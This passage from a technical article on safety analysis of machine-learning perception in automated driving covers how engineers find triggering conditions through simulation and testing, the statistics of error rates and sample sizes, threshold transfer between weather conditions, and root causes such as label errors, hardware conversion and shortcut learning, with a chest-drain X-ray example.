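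The researchers compared 512 of the agents' layouts with two random sets of the same size. The robot completed the task in about 80% of runs on the random layouts and less often on the agents' layouts. Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point were especially difficult, and one such layout led to 144 collisions in 50 runs.

The comparison favours the agents, because they usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and tiles, while the random layouts varied. A random generator set to the same maximum might have found just as many failures. Some of the agents' layouts broke the rules by including more than ten obstacles, and failures in those layouts fall outside the robot's operational design domain. The clusters near the start are a real triggering condition for the simulated robot, but nobody has tested them on a physical one.

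### From failing photographs to readable rules

Fahmy and colleagues' method, SEDE, combines real photographs with simulated images. The photographs show real failures but rarely come with exact measurements of the light or the angle of a face. The simulator provides these measurements, though only for the artificial images it generates.

They applied it to three neural networks for cameras that monitor drivers. Two classify the direction of the driver's head, and the third locates 27 points on the face. The team had trained all three on simulated faces and then fine-tuned them on photographs.

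SEDE first creates a heatmap for each failing photograph, which records how much each neuron in one layer contributed to the output. It groups photographs with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that they failed for the same reason. This produced 31 clusters. Each has a central photograph and a radius, which is the heatmap distance from the centre to the farthest member. A simulated image belongs to the cluster if

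$$\frac{\text{heatmap distance from the central photograph}}{\text{radius of the cluster}} \leq 1$$

SEDE then searches the simulator's parameters three times for each cluster. It looks first for varied images that belong to the cluster, then for similar images on which the network fails, and finally for images that closely resemble those failures but which the network gets right. Comparing the last two sets shows where the boundary between failure and success lies.

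Because the simulator's parameters are known for every image, another algorithm can express that boundary as a readable rule, such as "the network fails if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees." Engineers can then estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far.

To check the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new simulated images for each. They also retrained the networks with images that matched the rules and tested the retrained networks on photographs. For comparison, they retrained the networks with the same number of random simulated images.

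| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images matching a rule | Original accuracy on photographs | Change after retraining with SEDE | Change after retraining with random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the face | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 80.06% | +6.07 points | −2.65 points |
| Head direction, simple simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 51.65% | +4.50 points | −7.32 points |
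| Head direction, detailed simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 51.03% | +18.65 points | +4.54 points |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 rules. Most of the failures seemed to depend on several parameters at once, such as a turned head together with light from a certain angle. A test matrix that varies one condition at a time could miss these failures.

The reported gains from retraining are probably somewhat overstated. The team retrained each network three times and kept the version that did best on the test photographs, so the photographs were no longer an independent test. However, the networks retrained on random images were selected the same way and still did worse. The head-direction results are also narrow, because all the test photographs show one person.

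The evidence that the conditions are real is indirect, because the team tested the rules themselves only on simulated images. Retraining with images that matched the rules improved accuracy on photographs, while retraining with random images made two of the networks worse. The rules as a whole therefore capture something that matters outside the simulator, but this doesn't show that each rule has identified the right cause.

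### The gap between simulated and real images

In the same experiment, an engineer who relied on the simulator's error rates would have badly misjudged all three networks. After fine-tuning, the two head-direction networks were right on more than 85% of simulated images but only about half of the photographs. The network that locates points on the face did better on photographs, scoring 80% compared with 43% on simulated images. Some of these differences may come from the faces and poses in each set.

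Simulation also misses conditions that the simulator can't render. SEDE produced no rules for five of the 31 clusters. For four of them, the search found no simulated images similar enough to the photographs. For the fifth, it found no failures, possibly because the real cause was jewellery, which the simulator doesn't include. Weather is hard to simulate because realistic sensor models are complex and need a lot of computing power, as the earlier paper by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues notes.

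More realistic images seem to help. On the head-direction task, SEDE gained about four times as much with the detailed simulator as with the simple one, but it also used more retraining images, so realism may not explain the whole difference. The detailed simulator took 100 seconds per image instead of 20, and the three searches took 400 hours instead of 80.

Engineers should treat a condition that has caused a failure only in simulation as a candidate triggering condition until they can reproduce the failure with real sensor data. A condition that causes no failure in a simulator may still cause one on the road.

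### Errors that match no condition a person can name

Even with real data, some errors have no obvious explanation. Bosch's experts could suggest a new condition for 33 of the scenes flagged for missed vehicles, but not for the other 29. This supports Czarnecki and Kuwajima's doubts about relying on triggering conditions. Zhang and colleagues' results don't resolve these doubts. Before the evaluation, the researchers replaced every error outside their defined groups with a correct answer, so the experiment measures how well the method finds errors that people could already name.

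Some of the 29 scenes may have been flagged by chance, because under Bosch's rule a single clearly surprising miss is enough to flag a scene with fewer than 20 data points. Others may have a cause that the experts could not see. Adee's thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), acknowledges that engineers can never rule out completely unknown conditions on open roads.

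Engineers can define a condition by the network's features without naming it, for example by treating any image within the radius of a known failure cluster as suspect. A runtime monitor could apply such a rule without anyone understanding what the images have in common. But developers can learn little from the rule about what data to collect, and they would have to rebuild it after retraining because the features change. It also can't catch a new kind of failure that lies far from every known cluster.

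Engineers can also set an overall error budget, which limits the total rate of dangerous errors, including unexplained ones. Suppose a detector has ten dangerous runs of misses per million approaches, and known conditions account for six. If engineers eliminate those six, they can judge whether the remaining four are acceptable. However, the total applies only to roads like those in the test data. If the cars move to a region where an unknown condition is more common, they may exceed the budget unexpectedly. Confirming such a low rate also takes a very large amount of testing.

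A team can reasonably count scattered, unexplained misses against the budget, but long runs of misses are worth the experts' time even if nobody yet knows the cause.

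## Testing whether a condition lowers performance

Analysis, test failures and simulation produce a list of candidate conditions, some of which may not affect the function. To test each one, engineers compare the function's error rate with and without the condition, on data that was not used to identify it. Herd, Kelly and Trapp, in *CUBICS* (2026), found that separate estimates for each driving situation revealed weaknesses and data gaps that a single rate for the same detector had hidden.

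### Comparing two error rates

Suppose a detector misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians in dry weather (4%) and 3 of 30 in rain (10%). The miss rate is higher in rain, but with only 30 pedestrians, one more miss would raise it by more than three percentage points. Each rate therefore needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples.

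The textbook formula, the Wald interval, works poorly for rates near 0 or 1, which is where a good detector's error rate lies. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, however small the sample. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated several methods for text classifiers and found the Wald interval among the least accurate. The Wilson interval did better. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

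$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The effect on the midpoint is roughly that of adding four imaginary cases, two of them errors.

The Wilson interval for the pedestrian miss rate runs from 3.0% to 5.4% in dry weather and from 3.5% to 25.6% in rain, so rain may make no difference. If the detector had missed 30 of 300 pedestrians in rain, the rate would still be 10%, but the interval would narrow to 7.1% to 13.9%, and the team could conclude that the detector does worse on the rainy images.

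Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference as well. With 30 pedestrians, combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range from 0.7 percentage points better in rain to 21.7 points worse. With 300, the range is 2.8 to 10.1 points worse.

### When the scenes differ in other ways

Even a clear difference may not come from the rain. The rainy recordings may come from another city, with denser traffic and more pedestrians half hidden behind cars. A factor that accompanies the condition and also affects the errors is called a confounder. It can create a difference, hide one or reverse it.

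Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar-based car detectors on winter recordings from Michigan and Canada and found that accuracy tended to rise as the snow got heavier. Filtering the snowflakes out of the Michigan data improved average precision by 6.7% on average, so the falling snow did interfere with detection, but the upward trend remained. Cars in the snowier frames returned more laser points (a correlation of 0.82), although they were not significantly closer. Yang and Bos think that snow lying on a car makes it bigger and scatters the laser light back more evenly. A team that looked only at the trend might conclude that heavy snow is harmless and overlook that detection may suffer early in a snowstorm, when snow is falling but has not yet coated the cars.

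*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) gives an example in which weather influences both bright light and the detector. Bright light on its own lowers performance, but bright and dim scenes also differ in weather, so a safety measure based on comparing them could be counterproductive.

One remedy is to pair each case that has the condition with the most similar case that lacks it, and to compare only within pairs. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* applies this to 24,424 simulated pedestrians. The score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. The network scored lowest on two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, numbers 9 and 23.

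| Pedestrian figure | Gap to the four best figures, all cases | Gap after pairing similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 to 18 points | −3 to 5 points |
| 23 | 18 to 20 points | 22 to 24 points |

The pairs matched on distance, visibility, size and position in the image. Figure 9 mostly appeared in difficult positions, so more training images of it would probably not help much. Figure 23 itself seems hard for the network. Pairing only controls for labelled attributes, though, and real rain scenes rarely have labels for everything that might matter. A realistic simulator or a test track avoids this problem.

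### Testing many conditions at once

At the usual 5% level, a test of a condition that has no effect still has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. A team that tests 20 such conditions independently will flag at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 conditions would be tested at 0.25%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the conditions the team flags. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends it for reporting which of many tests gave significant results.

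The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both make it easier to overlook a real effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 20,000 studies, each with 20 outcomes, three of which had a real effect. Uncorrected tests would find about 2.4 of the three on average, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni and 1.5 for Benjamini–Hochberg. In safety work, an overlooked condition can lead to deaths, which is worse than the extra testing a false alarm requires. It therefore makes sense to screen the list of conditions without a strict correction, retest the suspicious ones on new data, and apply the correction to the retests.

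The number of tests is not always known in advance, for instance when a program keeps splitting the data into smaller groups. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) handles this with a fixed error budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery restores part of it. Some tests also go unreported. An engineer who tries three definitions of "heavy rain" and reports only the one with the largest effect has still run three tests. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), an evaluation of driving models, corrects for every test in the original analysis, including those left out of its final tables.

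### Frames from the same drive

A detector that misses a parked van in one video frame will probably miss it again half a second later. The second miss adds little information, so a formula that treats the two frames as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

The validation part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, has 6,019 annotated frames, but they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. A standard correction estimates how many independent frames they are worth. With $B$ frames per scene and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors in frames of the same scene, it is

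$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(B - 1)}$$

With about 40 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same scene, the 6,019 frames provide as much information as about 290 independent frames. If the frames in each scene were perfectly correlated, they would provide only as much as 150. Anglin shows that intervals computed from texts need a similar adjustment when one person wrote several of the texts.

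Engineers can also avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole scenes, as *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150, allowing repeats, and keep all the frames of each.
2. Calculate the error rate, or the difference between two rates.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

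This method fails when the recordings contain no errors, because every resample then has an error rate of zero.

### The smallest sample that can show a low error rate

A test without any errors can still put an upper limit on the true rate. Suppose that the true rate is $\alpha$. The chance that $n$ independent units, such as separate drives, all turn out free of errors is $(1-\alpha)^n$. To claim that the rate is below $\alpha$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, the team needs this chance to be no greater than $\delta$:

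$$(1-\alpha)^n \leq \delta$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-\alpha)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

To show a rate below 1% with a 5% chance of error, $n$ must be at least $-2.996 / -0.01005 = 298.1$, so the team needs 299 units. With a 2.5% chance of error, it needs 368. At the 5% level, $n$ is about $3/\alpha$, so a limit ten times lower requires about ten times as much data. For example, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 units.

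A stricter error probability requires far fewer additional units. Suppose a safety case relies on ten conditions all meeting the 1% limit, and the team divides the 2.5% error probability by ten to keep the overall chance of error at 2.5%. Each condition then needs 597 units instead of 368.

These numbers are minimums because they assume no errors. At the 5% level, a single error raises the number of units required for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Even a detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 units without an error.

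### A threshold chosen in one condition and used in another

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) combine these ideas in a study of lidar-based car detectors. Each detector consists of four neural networks with the same design but different random starting points, and it reports a car only if at least three of them detect it. It then rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Patel and Jung tried two measures of uncertainty: how much the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differ, and how uncertain their predictions are that a car is present.

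Their performance target limits the wrong detections that get past the threshold:

$$\text{wrong-acceptance rate} = \text{average over frames of } \frac{\text{wrong detections accepted}}{\text{all detections accepted}}$$

A threshold chosen in clear weather comes with a statistical guarantee only for similar data. To find out whether it also works in rain, Patel and Jung use the following test:

1. Use a tenth of the data to set up a list of possible thresholds, and divide the rest equally into a selection part and a test part.
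2. In the clear-weather selection data, start with the strictest threshold and loosen it step by step. Keep the last one for which the data still show, at a 5% chance of error, that the limit is met.
3. Apply this threshold unchanged to the rain test data and calculate a 95% interval for the wrong-acceptance rate.
4. Compare the interval with the limit.

| Outcome | What the test found | What follows |
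|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The whole interval is within the limit | Use the threshold in the new condition, provided that enough real cars still reach the planning software |
| Not applicable | The whole interval is above the limit | The supplier chooses a threshold for that condition or one that works in several; or the car maker restricts the function or adds a safeguard elsewhere in the car |
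| Not determined | The limit lies inside the interval | Record more independent data and treat the condition as unverified |
| No threshold selected | Even the strictest threshold failed in the original condition | Record more data there or ask for a different limit |

They ran the test in both directions between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between nuScenes and KITTI, another public driving dataset. The change of dataset served as a control because it changes the sensor, the place and the trained detector at once. Before calculating any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and exploratory limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test could reach a decision.

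### Counting frames and counting recordings

When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable, but only 5 were when they treated each continuous recording as one unit. All five came from nuScenes and were applicable at the 10% limit. The other 235 were inconclusive about the new condition.

The 240 outcomes include five random divisions of the same data, so they are not 240 separate experiments. The contrast still shows how much of the apparent evidence came from counting similar frames separately. Patel and Jung consider the recording the right unit unless someone shows that the frames are independent. Even recordings may not be independent, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one longer drive.

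The minimum sample explains why so few outcomes were decided. The 150 nuScenes scenes are fewer than the 299 that selecting a threshold at the 1% limit requires, even before the division into parts. Only 24 of the scenes show rain in daylight, which left 9 to 12 for each part. Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives the lowest limit that 12 scenes without a single wrong acceptance can show at 2.5% error, the error probability for one side of a 95% interval:

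$$\alpha = 1 - 0.025^{1/12} \approx 26\%$$

The frame-based results are still useful hints about where to look. At the 1% limit, only a position-and-size threshold transferred from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Thresholds transferred from near to far distance or from clear weather to rain often failed at the 10% limit, while those transferred the other way passed. These failures largely persisted when Patel and Jung kept each recording entirely within one part, so neighbouring frames split between the selection and test data don't explain them. But the rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study doesn't show that rain caused the failures.

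A threshold could also pass the test while rejecting most correct detections. At the 1% limit, every transferred threshold that the frame-based test judged applicable kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Some kept almost none and still passed, because a frame in which the detector accepts nothing counts as having no wrong acceptances. Thresholds chosen in the new condition did little better, with medians of up to 33%, so the strict limit caused much of the loss. Patel and Jung therefore want every applicable outcome reported with the share of correct detections kept, and they call for a second target on missed cars.

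These percentages apply to fairly weak detectors. The nuScenes detector had completed only about half of its planned training and found 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold rejected further detections. A better detector could keep far more correct detections, but proving a low rate would take just as many recordings.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) found a similar problem in a camera-based detector that was allowed to miss up to 20% of objects. The detector missed 25% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and 28% to 36% at night with a threshold chosen on clear days. Separate thresholds brought the misses back within 20% but produced up to 117 false alarms per image at night.

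### Why a common score missed the change in rain

Engineers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When Patel and Jung counted frames in the four transfers below, thresholds selected at the 10% limit let through too many wrong detections in the new condition.

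| Change | AUROC | Wrong detections among all detections, before any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the AUROC rose slightly, while the wrong-acceptance rate went from 9% to 17%. AUROC depends only on how well the measure ranks wrong detections above correct ones, not on how many wrong ones there are. For example, a threshold might accept 80% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones whether or not it rains. If 33 of 100 detections are wrong, it accepts 53.6 correct and 3.3 wrong on average, so 5.8% of the accepted detections are wrong. If 42 of 100 are wrong, that share rises to 8.3%, but the AUROC stays the same.

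The wrong detections in rain were also distributed differently across frames, which affects the average. A frame counts as 10% if one of its ten accepted detections is wrong, but as 100% if its only accepted detection is wrong. Correct detections had lower uncertainty on KITTI than on nuScenes, so the nuScenes threshold was too loose for KITTI. A team relying on AUROC would have noticed the problem at far distance but missed it in rain and on KITTI.

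### Why "not determined" does not mean safe

A test may find no significant increase in errors only because it has too little data. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no effect, but not for it. The "applicable" outcome requires showing that any effect is too small to matter, which takes a different method, such as checking whether the whole confidence interval lies within an acceptable range.

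Suppose a detector fails in 10% of rain scenes, when the limit is 1%. It still has a 28% chance of passing 12 scenes without a failure ($0.9^{12} = 0.28$), and a team that took a clean result as proof of safety would then approve it. Showing that the failure rate is above the limit takes much less data than showing that it is below. Two failures in 12 scenes would be enough to show, at 2.5% error, that the rate is above 1%.

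Treating "not determined" as a pass would also reward teams for testing less, since tests with the smallest samples are almost never conclusive. "Not determined" doesn't prove danger either, and tests of a good detector will often end this way. Until more data arrive, the condition counts as unverified, and the car maker can't use the result to argue that the function is safe under that condition.

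The team can work out how much to record before it starts. To test a 1% limit in rain, it needs at least 368 rain scenes. If 24 of every 150 scenes show rain in daylight, as in the nuScenes validation set, the team must record 2,300 scenes, or about 13 hours of driving at 20 seconds per scene. That much driving is practical, but the scenes must also be independent, so the team would have to collect them on many separate drives, in different places and on different rainy days. Patel and Jung suggest recording a rare condition more often than it occurs in normal driving. This supplies the rain scenes but distorts the overall error rate, which the team can correct by weighting each condition by how common it is.

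## Tracing a condition to its root cause

Suppose tests show that a detector misses more cars in fog. Several weaknesses could explain this, and each needs a different remedy. The requirements may not cover fog. The training set may contain too few foggy images, or annotators may have left faint cars unlabelled. The network may rely on a cue that fog removes, or the camera may record too little detail for anyone to find the car. The detector may also work on the developers' computers and fail only on the smaller computer in the car.

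ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on classes of root cause, which ISO placed directly after the one on the cause-and-effect chain. A practical division for a detector has six classes:

| Root cause | How it leads to misses in fog | Telling sign | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Nobody asked for detection in fog, so nobody collected data for it | The function meets its requirements and the car is still dangerous | Ask whether a function that met every requirement perfectly would be safe |
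| Target hardware | Converting the network for the car's computer changes its calculations | The same image gives different outputs on the two computers | Run recorded images on both |
| Sensor | Too little contrast reaches the camera | People who look at the recording miss the car too | Show people the same recording, or add another sensor |
| Bad labels | Unlabelled cars teach the network that faint cars are background | Some "false alarms" turn out to be real cars | Relabel a random sample |
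| Too few examples | The network has seen little fog | It does well on foggy training images and badly on new ones | Add foggy images in steps and plot the gain |
| Model or training | The network relies on a cue that fog removes, or is too simple for the task | Errors follow the cue, or occur even on training images | Change the cue or the model and keep everything else the same |

The table lists the tests roughly in order of increasing effort. Rereading the requirements takes an afternoon, while collecting thousands of foggy images can take a whole winter.

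### A gap in the requirements

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical case. An automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian, hidden between two of them, is about to step out. The car keeps to its lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop. The functional insufficiency is that the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area. The root cause is that the specification doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. The paper therefore derives a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

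This root cause lies in the specification rather than in machine learning. A planner with hand-written rules would make the same mistake if its programmers worked from the same specification. More pictures of visible pedestrians wouldn't help, because even a perfect detector can't detect a pedestrian who is hidden. The new labels would help only if engineers also required the car to respond to hidden areas, for example by slowing down. The paper therefore adds hidden pedestrians to the list of things the car must be able to handle.

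### Differences between development and target hardware

Developers often convert a network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers before installing it, to save time and power. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four common tools and compared each decision with the original model's. None of the 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision changed any decisions. Some of the 8-bit conversions of image classifiers clearly reduced accuracy. Four others kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions. One of these corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points.

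In these four conversions, the decisions that changed were mostly ones the original model had been nearly undecided about. Foggy images probably include many such cases, so performance in fog could drop even if the average stays the same. The team should therefore compare the two computers image by image. Rane found that the 200 images the original model was least sure about were enough to flag every image-classifier conversion that changed at least 0.5% of decisions. Rane tested classifiers, not detectors, and none on a car's computer, so the percentages may not carry over to cars.

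If the outputs differ, repeating the comparison at higher precision shows whether rounding is responsible. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a model that lost 3.24 points on its target computer. The loss appeared with 16-bit numbers, before any 8-bit rounding, and the other models lost less than 0.4 points at that precision, so rounding was an unlikely cause. The affected model was the only one that used a certain image-resampling operation. The two software versions of that operation probably follow different conventions, though the developers had not yet confirmed this.

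### What the sensor can record

If people can find the car in the camera's recording, the recording contains enough information and the sensor isn't the limit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into a testable requirement. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in images altered in eight ways, such as blur, noise and artificial frost. Hu and colleagues measured each visible loss of quality as

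$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}$$

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. For frost, their results led to the requirement that a network's accuracy must not fall as long as $\Delta_v$ is at most 0.84. They tested 13 image classifiers against such requirements and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed.

The people in the comparison must see exactly what the network receives, at the same resolution, because a person standing at the roadside sees more than the camera records. If they fail, the result is less conclusive, because a network may pick up faint patterns that people overlook, and few people can read raw radar data. The comparison must also cover the right task. In Nolte and colleagues' case, a human driver can't see the hidden pedestrian either, but a careful driver slows down.

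When a camera records a poor image in fog, something other than the fog may be the cause. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that weather, lenses, image processing and faulty transmission can all alter an image and reduce detection. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort such problems by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They treat hardware, calibration and software problems as faults under ISO 26262, and environmental interference as a matter for ISO 21448. Engineers can distinguish the two groups by recording the same foggy scene with a second camera that has just been cleaned and calibrated. If the second recording is clear, the team should inspect the first camera before changing the detector.

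### Mistakes in the labels

Bad labels can both cause errors and hide them. During training, an unlabelled car teaches the network to treat similar shapes as background. During testing, detecting an unlabelled car counts as a false alarm, and missing it isn't recorded as an error. A team that checks only the recorded misses will never find these cars. It should instead relabel a random sample of whole images, using annotators who can't see the detector's output.

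Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four public datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. This raised the number of labelled objects in KITTI from 39,597 to 63,348. Much of the increase came from small objects and from regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". Among objects that were at least 40 pixels high and had strong agreement on their class, the missing labels were only 2.4% of the original total. In a sample of 600 images, experts found that the old labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects and the new ones missed 11.6%.

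The detectors' scores changed with the labels, but their ranking stayed much the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but not for showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of cars in fog. Software can't yet replace the human check. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the label errors.

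Relabelling reveals wrong labels but not why annotators made the mistakes. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, put that question to 20 experts in 19 interviews, at six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They identified 18 recurring problems:

- Six concern completeness, such as missing rare cases or too little data from rain and night.
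- Five concern accuracy, such as wrong classes and badly drawn boxes.
- Seven concern consistency, such as annotators who interpret the same rule differently.

Several of the causes lay outside the annotators' own work. One team used a list of object classes from the United States that didn't include trams. One expert said annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages of guidelines, and another recalled that it was at first unclear how to label scenes with poor visibility. Annotators often didn't know what the data were for, because the requirements had passed through several companies before reaching them.

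The interviews show what experienced people believe goes wrong, not how often each problem occurs in a dataset. Saeeda and colleagues dropped every problem that came up three times or fewer, which may have removed rare but serious ones. Some of the 18 entries, such as the lack of a feedback loop between reviewers and annotators, are causes of bad labels, not kinds of bad label. The list is still a useful set of questions to ask after a relabelling test finds a problem. Four industry experts who reviewed it saw similar uses for it, including root-cause analysis.

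### Guide words for datasets

Engineers can also look for weaknesses in a dataset before they cause errors. ISO/PAS 8800 calls this dataset safety analysis and applies it to a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) adapts four established methods to it. One applies guide words to the data, as the hazard and operability study applied them to a detector's output. For fog, the paper's guide words "no", "less" and "wrong" might produce the following table.

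| Guide word | Weakness in the dataset | Possible root cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No foggy images at night | The requirements listed fog and night separately |
| Less | Few distant cars in fog | The team counted foggy images but not the cars in them |
| Wrong | Faint cars left unlabelled | The guidelines didn't cover poor visibility |

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, starting with a hazard, such as failing to detect a car in fog, and branching down through the possible causes to specific gaps in the data. It suits a failure that has already happened. Guide words can reveal gaps that no test has exposed, but Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues warn that they take a lot of work and depend on expert judgement.

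### Too few examples

To test for a shortage of data, the team trains the detector several times with more and more foggy images and plots the miss rate on a fixed test set. The results might look like this:

| Foggy training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in fog | 30% | 22% | 18% | 16% |

The first doubling of the number of images lowers the miss rate by 8 percentage points, the next by 4 and the last by 2. If the pattern continues, it will level off at about 14%. If the detector misses 4% of cars in clear weather, fog still adds 12 points at 8,000 images, and more images of the same kind can remove only about 2 of those points.

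*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) provides a theory for what remains. It compares error rates between groups of people, but the reasoning also works for foggy and clear images:

$$\text{extra error in fog} = \Delta\text{variance} + \Delta\text{bias} + \Delta\text{noise}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between fog and clear weather. Variance is error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it usually shrinks as the set grows. Bias comes from a model that isn't flexible enough, so reducing it requires a different model. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs, and the only way to reduce it is to add another measurement, such as radar.

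*FogDrive* (2026) shows that training a detector on foggy rather than clear images raised the share of labelled objects it found in dense simulated fog from 25% to 59%. According to the paper, fog destroys information, so the sensor cannot resolve some distant vehicles, but training on fog teaches the detector to use the faint evidence that remains. The fog-trained detector found only 64% of objects in light fog, so the density of the fog probably explains few of its misses in dense fog.

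This test can give misleading results in two ways. The new foggy images may also show new roads and new kinds of cars, which could produce the gain on their own. As a control, the team can add the same number of clear images from the same roads instead. The test set may also contain frames from the same drives as the training set, in which case the detector does well on fog that closely resembles its training images, and the team can miss the shortage of foggy training data.

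Adding data can even make a dataset more ambiguous. *Data-IQ* (2022) found that, in tabular data, the share of ambiguous cases grew with the size of the dataset because more cases had similar features but different outcomes. Something similar could happen with foggy images if annotators label a grey smudge as a car in one image and as background in another.

### The chest-drain case

A well-known medical case shows how a network can learn the wrong cue from a large dataset. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Both the collapse and the drain are visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained to detect collapsed lungs and other conditions. A radiologist who reviewed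 the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and the team calculated the AUROC for cases with and without them. The AUROC here is the probability that an X-ray with a collapsed lung gets a higher score than one without. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. A detector is supposed to find untreated patients, who are in far more danger.

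These figures don't prove that the network used the drain, since an untreated collapse might be smaller and harder to see. Later work made that explanation less likely. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that a network of the same type did poorly on X-rays without drains, whatever the size of the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar gap in another dataset, 0.85 for X-rays with drains and 0.77 without. The most direct evidence comes from *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), in which X-rays with drains received higher disease scores whether or not the lung had collapsed.

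Developers can keep a network from relying on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) presented a network that performed about as well without drains, while the performance of the other networks it tested fell by 5.3% to 8.8%. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the bias by training with annotations drawn on the images.

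The gap looks much smaller in a newer model called MedCLIP. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, they compared collapsed lungs with drains against other X-rays also labelled as having a drain. A drain can't help a network tell these apart, so a network could rely on drains and still show a small gap. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung also came from another network. The researchers inspected five X-rays and saw drains in three that were labelled "no drain".

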